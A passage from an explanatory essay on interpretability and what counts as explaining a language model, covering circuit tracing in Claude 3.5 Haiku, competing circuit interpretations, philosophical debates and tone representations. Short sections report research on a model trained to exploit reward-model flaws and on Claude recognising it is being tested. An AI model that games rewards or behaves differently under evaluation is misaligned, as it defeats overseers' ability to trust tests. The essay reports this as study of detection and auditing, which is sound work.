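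When asked how it got 95, Haiku said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to add through a separate process. According to a summary of a July 2026 Anthropic paper, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude can report on a small set of its representations, which sit on top of much more automatic processing. If Haiku's addition is part of that automatic processing, asking the model would not reveal how it adds.

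The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a table of astronomical observations, in which a measurement began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The volume numbers count up from 1959, so the model can work out the year by adding 36 to 59. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A developer sorting the training data by subject would have had little reason to group journal references with arithmetic.

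Researchers have a more complete account of addition in a much simpler network. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) fully verified the method used by a transformer that only adds whole numbers. The researchers then built this network into a larger one and trained the larger network to subtract as well. The larger network reused much of the addition circuit.

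### Why Haiku declines to answer about some names

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not know the name, so it apologised and said it could find no record of him. When they gave it the same question as plain text to continue, rather than as a conversation, it wrote that he plays pickleball. A statistical argument explains why pretraining encourages such guesses, but examining the circuit inside the network shows how the assistant avoids guessing here.

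In a conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for an unfamiliar name, Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty.

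The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but has not learned the requested fact. Suppose the "can't answer" features receive 10 units of input by default, and the model declines if at least 5 remain. A very famous name might subtract 9, leaving 1, so the model answers. An unknown name subtracts nothing, so the model declines. A moderately familiar name might subtract 6, leaving 4, so the model would answer even if it had not learned the fact.

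This seems to have happened when the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the features were inactive and the model said it could not name a paper.

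The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features by large amounts to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. Even so, the explanation suggests a specific test for developers, which is to ask about people whose names are well known but whose work is not.

### Where the method fails

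Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method had worked on them. They report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it explained only a small part of the model's computation.

One reason is that the replacement does not match the original. In a small 18-layer test model, the two agreed on the most likely next token in 50% of cases, although Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest tokens. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%. Researchers can add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly for a given prompt, but these terms have no interpretation. For one harmful request disguised with irregular capital letters, the graph showed almost only correction terms for the disguised words, so the researchers could not trace why the model had refused.

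A replacement model can also produce the same outputs as the original model through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with its measured effect in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed activations in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over many layers.

A LessWrong post, *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, identifies one reason a transcoder can misrepresent a network's circuit. In a small logical network whose real circuit was known, the transcoder replaced a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts, which the penalty on active features encouraged. The direct path from Dallas to Austin could be such a shortcut. The path through Texas is more credible, because it appeared even though the penalty favoured leaving it out,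 and the Sacramento experiment supported it in the original model.

The graphs also take attention as given, so they do not show why the model attends to one token and not another. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to option B but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. A label such as "say Austin" therefore often covers a group of features that researchers put together for a particular prompt, and other researchers might group them differently.

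### When several circuits fit

A circuit that perfectly reproduces a behaviour may be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It had learned "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour without error.

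The circuits also had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. For example, suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If values above 0.5 count as "true", the unit calculates "or". If only values above 1.5 count, it calculates "and". Both descriptions fit every input, but they lead to different accounts of how the network works.

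Méloux and colleagues then started from two possible procedures and searched for them in the network. They changed an intermediate value in the procedure, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the results agreed. Both procedures passed every test, in a total of 159 placements. Even exhaustive interventions did not single out one explanation, which matters because interventions are the main safeguard in the work on Haiku.

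As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logical rules at once reduced the number, though only up to four rules. This gives some reason to hope that a language model allows fewer interpretations, because it must use the same weights for a vast range of tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but argue that anyone who claims the problem disappears would have to show why. Many of the interpretations they found place the same procedure in different units, which matters less to someone who only wants to know the procedure.

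Some researchers describe addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics", while others find a version of the clock procedure known from modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as broadly compatible with both, but some features, such as those for numbers beginning with 95, do not fit the waves that the clock procedure uses. The model's weights determine its answers but not which simplified description of its addition is best.

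Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that a developer who wants to predict or control a model can use any description that reliably lets them do so. Someone who wants to know how the model really works needs stricter criteria, such as requiring a justification for leaving out the other parts of the network.

### Full accounts or useful tools?

Interpretability researchers disagree about which of these purposes should come first. An ambitious camp wants a full explanation of how networks work, while a pragmatic camp looks for interventions that help with particular problems. The division is rough, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes six approaches.

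Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a pragmatic approach in 2025. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on tasks that stand in for real safety problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites as one reason Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard favours whatever outperforms methods that use fewer resources and never look inside the model. Work that improves understanding without an immediate gain would lose out.

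Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a leading result that has drawn criticism, describes a method that turns activations into readable text. An autoencoder converts its input into another form and back, so the text must hold enough information to reconstruct the activation. In one test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agents with this tool did better than those using other methods. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which is an advantage for outsiders.

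*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method also found signs that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. But the method's descriptions may include invented details, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description. The paper on the method therefore used independent methods to check its audit findings.

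Circuit tracing can help with similar investigations. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One flaw was a preference for poems followed by an extra rhyme about the task. Features for these flaws were active in every conversation with a user, even when the flaws were irrelevant. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. A similar examination might have shown OpenAI whether training had linked goblins to playful answers or to the assistant in general.

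### What training theory and interpretability offer each other

A circuit diagram shows what a trained network does, but not why training produced that circuit. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and expect each field to fill gaps in the other. They describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement, while the quantities in learning mechanics are too basic to represent a concept such as "unfamiliar name".

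They think a theory of training could test assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted, such as that features are directions in the activations, that a circuit occupies only certain parts of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory might also provide a precise definition of a feature, which the field still lacks. Such a definition could perhaps rule out some of the rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues found.

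Interpretability also gives theorists specific things to explain. The best example is the induction head, a part of a transformer that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Their method shows only that, in Haiku, the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". Older work on small transformers explains why. One attention step marks each token with the token before it, so "Sally" is marked with "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, a later step finds the token with that mark and copies it.

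Induction heads form suddenly during training, and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of the company's research, lists the paper that reported this as a phase change. A simple calculation suggests why. Let $u$ be the strength of the marking step and $v$ that of the copying step. Marking is useless without copying and copying is useless without marking, so suppose that the benefit depends on $a = uv$ and that the loss is $(1-a)^2/2$. Training then strengthens each step at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. If they start out equal,

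$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(1-a)$$

which is the equation for learning a pattern of strength 1 in a two-layer linear network. If both steps start at 0.01, the circuit needs 3.5 units of time to reach a tenth of its full strength, but only another 2.2 to reach nine tenths. If they start at 0.001, the first stage takes 5.8 units and the second still takes 2.2. So the starting weights can change when the jump happens without making it much less sudden. This fits the PolyPythias models, in which the date of a similar jump depended on the random seed.

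The calculation is much simpler than a real transformer, and it starts from the two steps that interpretability researchers had found. Simon and colleagues cite several more detailed theories that also began with this discovery. They expect progress to be harder for features with richer meanings, because these are hard to describe mathematically. Their example is writing a formula that tells cats from dogs using the pixels of a photograph. A theory of how Haiku learned to decline questions about unknown people would be similarly difficult, because it would need a mathematical description of what makes a name familiar.

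## Is a complete mathematical description already an explanation?

Anyone who has Olmo 3's weights has a complete mathematical description of the model. They can calculate every activation for any text and get the same probabilities as the model. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this calculation also explains the output, partly because they want different things from an explanation.

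### Explaining a network by its training

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, wrote for neuroscientists but took their evidence from artificial networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and researchers understand those lines well enough to teach them to students. Researchers can also inspect all of the trained network's millions of weights, but they can explain how it tells a cat from a dog only by pointing to those weights. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through their objective, architecture and learning rule.

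They argue that, so far at least, people have needed a compact description of a system to understand it meaningfully. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similar list for the board game Go. People can write down a few good rules for Go, but the rules they leave out still matter a great deal.

A network that performs as well as a person must also learn many facts that do not follow from one another. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. Suppose a network has learned 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sets of answers but fewer than $2^{990}$ descriptions shorter than 990 binary digits, so fewer than one set in 1,000 can have a description that short.

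Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that a network is like a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure without following each atom. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. Learning mechanics partly avoids this problem because it tries to predict coarse quantities such as the loss, rather than what a network has learned about a particular subject.

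They do not rule out a short description of a trained network. They imagine an "intermediate language" in which people could write a powerful network by hand instead of training it. Nobody has such a language, but the later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a short description of how the model adds. Some abilities may therefore have short descriptions even if a store of unrelated facts does not.

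### Is understanding the code enough?

Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, replied that people can understand a network's code without understanding the network, just as they can know physics without understanding the brain. They also argued that code is easier to understand because a programmer can work out what a mistake in it will do, which nobody can always do for a mistake in a network's architecture. In their view, compactness is not the reason, since people would still understand the code better if a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code.

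The network that learned "exclusive or" supports their point about compactness. It had very few weights, but Méloux and colleagues could not settle on a single account of how it worked.

Ierusalem and Senin set a very high standard for understanding neural networks. A person who met it, if told that the best possible model for a task had 100 layers, could reply that 101 would be better. Ierusalem and Senin also want descriptions at every level of detail that together leave no surprises, and they find even the physics of gases inadequate. By that standard people understand very little about anything, so the lack of understanding is not specific to neural networks.

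Gyges argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that researchers understand the recipe for a neural network but mostly do not understand the result. Gyges accepts that a language model is literally autocomplete, built from statistics about words, but compares this to knowing that rivers are just water, which explains almost nothing about any given river. When Claude wrote a poem about bees, Gyges could explain the metre by the request and the subject by the training data, but had no idea how the matrices had produced the poem.

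Gyges also doubts that a short explanation always exists. If nothing in a network is wasted, the only correct explanation may be as large as the network itself. So Gyges largely agrees with Lillicrap and Kording about what researchers know, but they recommend studying the recipe, while Gyges emphasizes how much it leaves unexplained.

Interpretability researchers are betting that networks have explanations shorter than their complete mathematical description. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this bet the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to handle cases that were not in their training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if the conjecture is false. They agree that explanations compress, but add that the compression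 has to help somebody understand. A zip file compresses data but generally doesn't help anyone understand it. The conjecture covers only general methods, so it could hold for addition even if nothing shorter than a long list could capture what a network has learned about balloons.

### Gears and atoms

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI's architecture and its mechanics fully explain its behaviour in some sense, but they think this level of explanation is too low to be useful. They give the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds while a single shaft drives both. Quantum physics applies to every atom in it, but someone who asks how a differential works wants to hear about gears, and would be right to dismiss an answer about quantum fields.

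An explanation in terms of gears can still be mathematical. The gears in an ordinary differential make the speeds of the two wheels satisfy

$$\frac{v_{\text{left}} + v_{\text{right}}}{2} = v_{\text{drive}}$$

where $v_{\text{drive}}$ is the speed of the housing that the shaft turns. At 100 turns a minute, both wheels make 100 turns on a straight road. In a bend, the inner wheel might make 90 and the outer one 110. If one wheel is stuck, the other makes 200. The equation leaves out every atom, but it answers the question. So the dispute is less about whether mathematics can explain a network than about which quantities the mathematics should describe.

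The comparison works only if a network has something like gears. Engineers gave each part of a differential its own job, but nothing in the training objective requires a network's parts to have separate jobs. Circuit tracing failed on most of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried. Better tools may explain the rest, or there may be no simple parts to find.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) describes three levels at which one can explain any system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and why its solution is the right one. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents information and what steps it follows. The implementation level concerns how a physical system carries out those steps.

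One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, which explains why the total doesn't depend on the order of the items. At the algorithmic level, it might store prices as decimal digits and add them column by column. At the implementation level, cogs or a chip carry out that procedure. Two registers can add the same prices by different procedures, or use the same procedure on different hardware.

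Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply this scheme to language models and suggest methods from cognitive science for each level. At the computational level they start from the training objective, because developers chose it and know exactly what it is. This objective helps explain some odd errors. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29. Ku and colleagues think this is because 30 is more common in text.

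Researchers can also compare a model's answers with an ideal solution. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates systematically fail tests of this kind. If a model puts the chance of rain at 0.7 and the chance of no rain at 0.4, the total is too high by 0.1. Researchers can use the rules of probability to detect this error but not to explain it, so they have to look for its cause at another level.

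Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds the scheme useful but calls it a "leaky abstraction" because people have to argue for where they draw the boundaries. An abridged version, *three levels for large language model cognition*, illustrates each level with examples that differ from those of Ku and colleagues.

| Level | Ku and colleagues | Angelou's abridged version |
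|---|---|---|
| Computational | The training objective and comparisons with ideal solutions | The model's goal, such as following instructions, and perhaps scaling laws |
| Algorithmic | Representations and processes, inferred from behaviour such as systematic errors | Training algorithms, the trained model itself and its circuits |
| Implementation | Artificial neurons, circuits and patterns of activation | Hardware, such as graphics processors, and its rounding errors |

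Ku and colleagues put circuits at the implementation level, while Angelou puts them at the algorithmic level. The common claim that researchers already understand how a language model is implemented depends on this choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the implementation as matrix multiplications and hardware, and they think researchers know essentially everything about it. Researchers clearly do not know that much if the implementation includes circuits.

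*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. The account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, concerns a few parts of one trained model, comes from breaking that model into components, and covers the moment when it answers. A scaling law concerns whole networks, comes from fitting a curve to many training runs, and applies to models that nobody has trained yet. The two differ in all four respects, so neither can replace the other.

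The paper uses these axes to map research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to handle new cases long after it has memorised its training examples. Grokking illustrates why the temporal scope matters. An account of the finished network could describe the method it ended up with, but not explain why that method took so long to appear.

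### Would it help more to know Shakespeare?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, some people argued that knowledge of the subject matter was more useful than knowledge of transformers. Their example was the scene in *Julius Caesar* in which Decius Brutus persuades Caesar to go to the Senate, where Caesar's murderers are waiting. Suppose a user rewrites the scene so that Caesar stays at home, and asks GPT-4 to continue. Studying Shakespeare's plays, Early Modern English and Roman politics would be more helpful for predicting the continuation than studying the network's architecture. The same knowledge of the subject would also help to explain the continuation, or to write a prompt that leads to a different one.

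The argument also holds that as the loss falls, the model's probabilities approach those of the process that produced the text, so an expert on the text becomes an expert on the model. But the loss is an average, so a model with a low loss can still continue a rare text, such as a rewritten scene from Shakespeare, in ways an expert would not expect.

Knowledge of Shakespeare also helps less in explaining failures in verse. Earlier GPT models had trouble with rhymes and puns, probably because of tokenisation, which cuts text into fragments. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". A model that receives fragments has no direct access to letters or sounds, so it must learn which words rhyme in some other way. GPT-3 received 940 as one token but 941 as "9" and "41", and Millière and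 Buckner think this largely explains why such models could struggle with long sums. Tokenisation is a choice about how to prepare text, so someone who knew only the transformer's architecture would have missed this explanation too.

A Shakespeare scholar could predict much of what GPT-4 would write about Caesar, but might not foresee where its verse would go wrong. The scholar also could not predict habits that came from post-training, such as the tendency of OpenAI's later models to mention goblins.

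### "Just" predicting the next token

Many critics argue that a language model only predicts the next token and so cannot have richer abilities, such as thinking. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) collects several such statements, including the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge's remark that a language model is "just a statistical algorithm" and does not think. Others have labelled such arguments "justaism".

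Some researchers who stress prediction do not think it limits a model's abilities. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher quoted in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), calls next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about language models and adds that it is enough for them to solve reasoning problems they have not seen before.

Millière and Buckner call the critics' inference the redescription fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability simply because its workings can be described in less abstract terms. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony. To show that a system lacks an ability, critics would also need evidence that this kind of system cannot have it. Haiku's arithmetic can be correctly described as both next-token prediction and addition, because the model needs the sum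 to predict what follows "36+59=" and computes it by adding.

Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that calling a model a pattern matcher identifies the pressure that training puts on it but does not describe the resulting system. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, add that researchers have failed to predict many abilities from the objective, data and architecture alone. They reject the inference that a model trained on a simple objective must have limited abilities.

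Exposing the fallacy does not prove that language models think. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up a stored answer to anything a person might say to it. It would behave like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner therefore want evidence about how a model processes information as well as what it says. They argue that its architecture, objective, size and training data often do not settle the matter.

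Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, agrees that the redescription argument is "too cheap" and tries to supply the missing evidence. Klein argues that human language depends on structures richer than a list. For example, "old men and women" can mean that everyone is old or that only the men are, with the words in the same order. Klein claims that a transformer can work with lists at best, so it must use language by different means. Others can test this claim because it is about what the architecture can do. Klein limits the argument to very simple language models and is not entirely happy with the draft, but stands by the general argument.

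Grzankowski and colleagues make two arguments of their own, the first about what models are for. They argue that a language model becomes more than a text predictor when developers train it to answer questions and give advice. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its manufacturer adapted it for play with new colours and moulds. Even if they are right, a model's purpose does not explain how it works.

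For their second argument, they compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that cannot explain why the baseball model can answer questions about pitchers in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. A critic who replies that the model learned from texts about baseball is explaining the difference by the training data, not by the objective the two models share.

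### Four demands on an explanation

The baseball example is about why a model can do one thing rather than another, but people also want other things from an explanation. An account reproduces a model's behaviour if one can derive the model's outputs from it, however much work that takes. It predicts the behaviour if one can derive the outputs, or some feature of them, with less work than running the model. To answer "why this rather than that", it has to identify something that made the difference. To guide change, it has to show a developer what to alter and what the effect will be.

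If a model is small enough, its complete mathematical description can do all four. One example is the classifier for photographs of birds and cars that calculates $z = w_1 s + w_2 b$, where $s$ stands for the shape of the object and $b$ for the background. The formula reproduces every answer and predicts that the model will follow the shape whenever the two cues conflict and $w_1$ is larger than $w_2$. With weights of 3.2 and 2.8, the model calls a bird on a city street a bird rather than a car because shape has the larger weight. A developer who wants the model to rely even more on shape can train it on photographs in which the cues conflict, since each update then raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$.

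Nobody can read the answers off the formula in this way when the model has seven billion weights. The full calculation still reproduces every output, and anyone can use it to look for explanations by changing a word or a weight and running the model again. But somebody has to decide which changes to try and find a pattern in the results.

Reproducing a behaviour may also show only that something is possible. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) places language models on a scale from explanations of how something could happen to explanations of how it actually happens. A model that learns grammar from text can count against the claim that learning grammar requires innate knowledge of language, but it does not show that children learn the same way. Similarly, the "clock" procedure for modular addition would give the right answers, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues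 concluded that networks do not use it in practice.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis in an unusual case. She needs to know whether the model has followed the causes of the disease or superficial patterns in medical language. A high test score would not tell her, because shortcuts can also earn high scores. Queloz and Beckmann argue that even a complete mathematical specification, which would reproduce the model's output, would not tell her by itself. The numbers would differ between a sound procedure and a shortcut, but she could not tell from them alone which one the model had used.

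Critics of words like "understanding" could say that the doctor should trust only pattern matching that tracks the structure of the disease. Queloz and Beckmann reply that this brings back the concept of understanding under another name. The doctor has to find out why the model gave this diagnosis rather than another, whichever word she prefers.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe how researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, answered such a question by looking inside the network. A small Llama model had given 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activations that they had previously linked to dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model gave the right answer, so the finding explained the mistake and showed how to correct it.

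The table compares how far different accounts of a large language model meet the four demands.

| Account | Reproduces outputs | Predicts | Answers "why this rather than that" | Guides change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation from the weights | Exactly | Not with less work than running the model | By trying out changes | By trial and error |
| Full recipe, with seed and exact arithmetic | Exactly, after retraining | Not with less work than training | By retraining with one thing changed | By costly trial and error |
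| Scaling laws | No | Average loss and some test scores | Why one model has a lower loss than another | Model size and amount of text |
| Analysis of the training objective | No | Where errors are more likely | Why GPT-4 counts 30 letters better than 29 | Better ways to score guesses |
| Data attribution | No | Effects of removing data, in limited tests | Which examples made an answer more likely | Which data to add or remove |
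| Circuits | Partly | Where a mechanism may fail | For some prompts | Which features to steer |
| Knowledge of the subject | No | Likely content of an answer | When the reason lies in the subject | How to word a prompt |

An account of a model's behaviour can predict it, help control it or explain it without doing the other two. The neural network that forecasts benchmark scores predicts them well without showing why they rise. OpenAI's instruction to avoid mentioning goblins could suppress the word whether or not anyone knew where the habit came from. The company's investigation helped to explain the habit, which nobody had predicted.

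Lillicrap and Kording value the recipe largely because someone who knows the learning rule, architecture and objective can vary them to build new systems, while someone who has only the finished weights can do little beyond the original task. Ierusalem and Senin object that developers who vary the recipe are mostly searching for whatever works. The Olmo team's search for good post-training settings fits that description, but rules such as μP have replaced some of the trial and error with calculation.

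## What explains how a model changes the tone of a text?

Changing the tone of a text is an everyday job for a chatbot, and it has no single right answer. Suppose a guest has written this complaint to a restaurant:

> I regret to inform you that our reservation for Monday was moved from 7 p.m. to 8 p.m. without adequate notice. Consequently, we were obliged to wait for an hour.

The guest asks a model to make it casual but keep the facts, and the model answers:

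> Hi, you moved our Monday table from 7 to 8 and didn't really let us know, so we ended up waiting an hour.

| Formal version | Casual version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "I regret to inform you that" | "Hi" | A greeting replaces a set phrase |
| "our reservation for Monday" | "our Monday table" | Shorter, with an everyday word |
| "was moved" | "you moved" | The sentence now names who did it |
| "without adequate notice" | "didn't really let us know" | A contraction and a vaguer phrase |
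| "Consequently" | "so" | A plainer link |
| "were obliged to wait" | "ended up waiting" | A looser verb |

The day, the two times, the poor notice and the hour's wait had to stay, and the message had to remain a complaint. Even here, tone cannot be completely separated from content, because the formal version leaves open who moved the booking, while the casual one blames the restaurant.

### Objective, examples and ratings

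Web pages contain descriptions of similar events in many tones, and some give a formal sentence followed by a casual one. Casual words are more probable after a heading such as "a less formal version", so a network that tracks both the tone and the facts gets a lower loss. It is therefore unsurprising that models can change a text's tone. The pretraining objective does not determine which casual version a model will write, since several would fit, including "Hey, our table got bumped to 8".

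McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to replace improbable words with probable ones. This suggests that a model changing the tone of a text is most likely to get improbable facts wrong. If the restaurant had moved the table from 7.00 to 7.04, a model with this tendency would probably get the new time wrong more often than the old one.

Post-training can also influence style. If a judge gives a high score to a rewrite that opens with "Hi", the update makes that word more probable too, even if the word did not affect the score. Mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models may have spread in a similar way.

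Assistants also seem to write formally by default. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured formality by counting features such as Latinate words, hedges and linking words like "therefore". When the context was neutral, models wrote about as formally as they did for news and school.

This could help explain an imbalance that *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) reports in the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. When the model rewrote informal text to be formal, a classifier labelled 80% of the results as formal. When it rewrote formal text to be informal, only 11.2% were labelled as informal. When the task was to make polite text impolite, 34% of the outputs repeated the input. Newer models may do much better. Training data that favours edited prose could produce this imbalance, but so could a classifier that often fails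 to recognise informal writing. Removing informal text from the training data and retraining the model would be a more direct test.

### Sixteen billion operations per token

The full calculation includes every operation the model performs. The model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with eight billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token. Attention adds little for a short text. In Llama 3, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, comparing a token with 100 earlier ones takes about 52 million more operations, or 0.3%. At one operation per second, a person would need about 500 years to calculate one token and 15,000 years to calculate the 30 or so tokens of the casual complaint.

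Researchers can look for the part that deals with tone by running the casual complaint through the model twice, once after a request for a casual version and once after a request for a formal one, and subtracting the activations. This gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 differences at each token. They show how the changed word affected the output of every layer, but researchers still have to work out which differences relate to tone.

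### Separating tone from sentiment

The model has to change the tone without changing the sentiment, which is whether the text is positive or negative. A casual version that sounded pleased about the delay would be a bad rewrite. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines how tone and sentiment are related inside a network.

GPT-4o invented 300 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, each with a good and a bad outcome. It then described each outcome in eight ways, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different readers (specialists, the general public, children and peers). The 221 events that passed the checks gave 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts. A person who saw 80 pairs of texts without labels matched every pair to the right tones or readers.

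Du and colleagues ran the texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with seven or eight billion weights. For each event $s$ and way of writing $u$, they subtracted the activations for the bad outcome from those for the good one:

$$\Delta_{s,u} = h(x^{+}_{s,u}) - h(x^{-}_{s,u})$$

Here $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ are the two texts and $h$ gives the activations at one layer. Adding up these differences over all the training events and ways of writing, then scaling the total to length 1, gives the shared sentiment direction $B$. The remainder is what is left of a difference after removing the part that lies along $B$:

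$$B = \frac{\sum_{s,u}\Delta_{s,u}}{\left\|\sum_{s,u}\Delta_{s,u}\right\|}, \qquad R_{s,u} = \Delta_{s,u} - (\Delta_{s,u}\cdot B)\,B$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the difference between good and bad news is (1, 2) in formal texts and (1, −2) in casual ones. The two differences add up to (2, 0), so $B$ is (1, 0). Each difference has a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5, and $B$ captures 1 of that, or 20%. The remainder is (0, 2) for formal texts and (0, −2) for casual ones, so it can be used to tell them apart.

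The results for the real models were similar. On events not used to find $B$, the average difference pointed in almost the same direction as $B$, with a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975, where 1 means the same direction. But $B$ captured a median of only 0.172 to 0.301 of the squared length of a single difference. Averaging cancels whatever varies from text to text, so the average can align closely with $B$ even though most of a typical single difference does not.

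Much of the remainder presumably reflects the particular event and wording, but some of it depends on tone. Du and colleagues tested how often the remainder for an unseen event was closest to the average remainder for its own tone. The rate was 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of trials with shuffled tone labels. How these models represent bad news therefore depends partly on how formally the text states it.

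### Erasing and adding a tone

To test this further, the researchers found the three directions in which the average remainders of the four tones differ. Calling the space they span $S$, they erased it from the activations of unseen texts:

$$\widetilde{\Delta} = \text{proj}_B(\Delta) + R - \text{proj}_S(R)$$

The term $\text{proj}_S(R)$ is the part of the remainder that lies in $S$. In the two-activation example, $S$ is the second activation. Erasing it leaves (1, 0) for both the formal and the casual text, so nobody could tell them apart.

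In the three models, 46% to 54% of the measured tone structure survived the erasure. Erasing three random directions removed essentially none of it, and erasing directions computed from shuffled labels left 97% to 98%. So these few directions carry about half of the tone information that the tests could detect. The researchers erased them only from stored activations and did not let the model continue writing without them, so the test does not show that the model needs this information to write casually.

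Steering gives better evidence of an effect on writing. The researchers computed a direction for each tone by subtracting the average of all four versions of a text from the version in that tone. They averaged the result over events and outcomes, removed the part along $B$ and scaled it to length 1. While Llama wrote, they changed its activations $h$ at layer 20 to

$$h' = h + \beta\,\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{4096}}\,a$$

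where $a$ is the tone direction and $\beta$ was 50. Since $\sqrt{4096}$ is 64, the addition was 50/64, or 78%, as long as the original activation, which is a large push.

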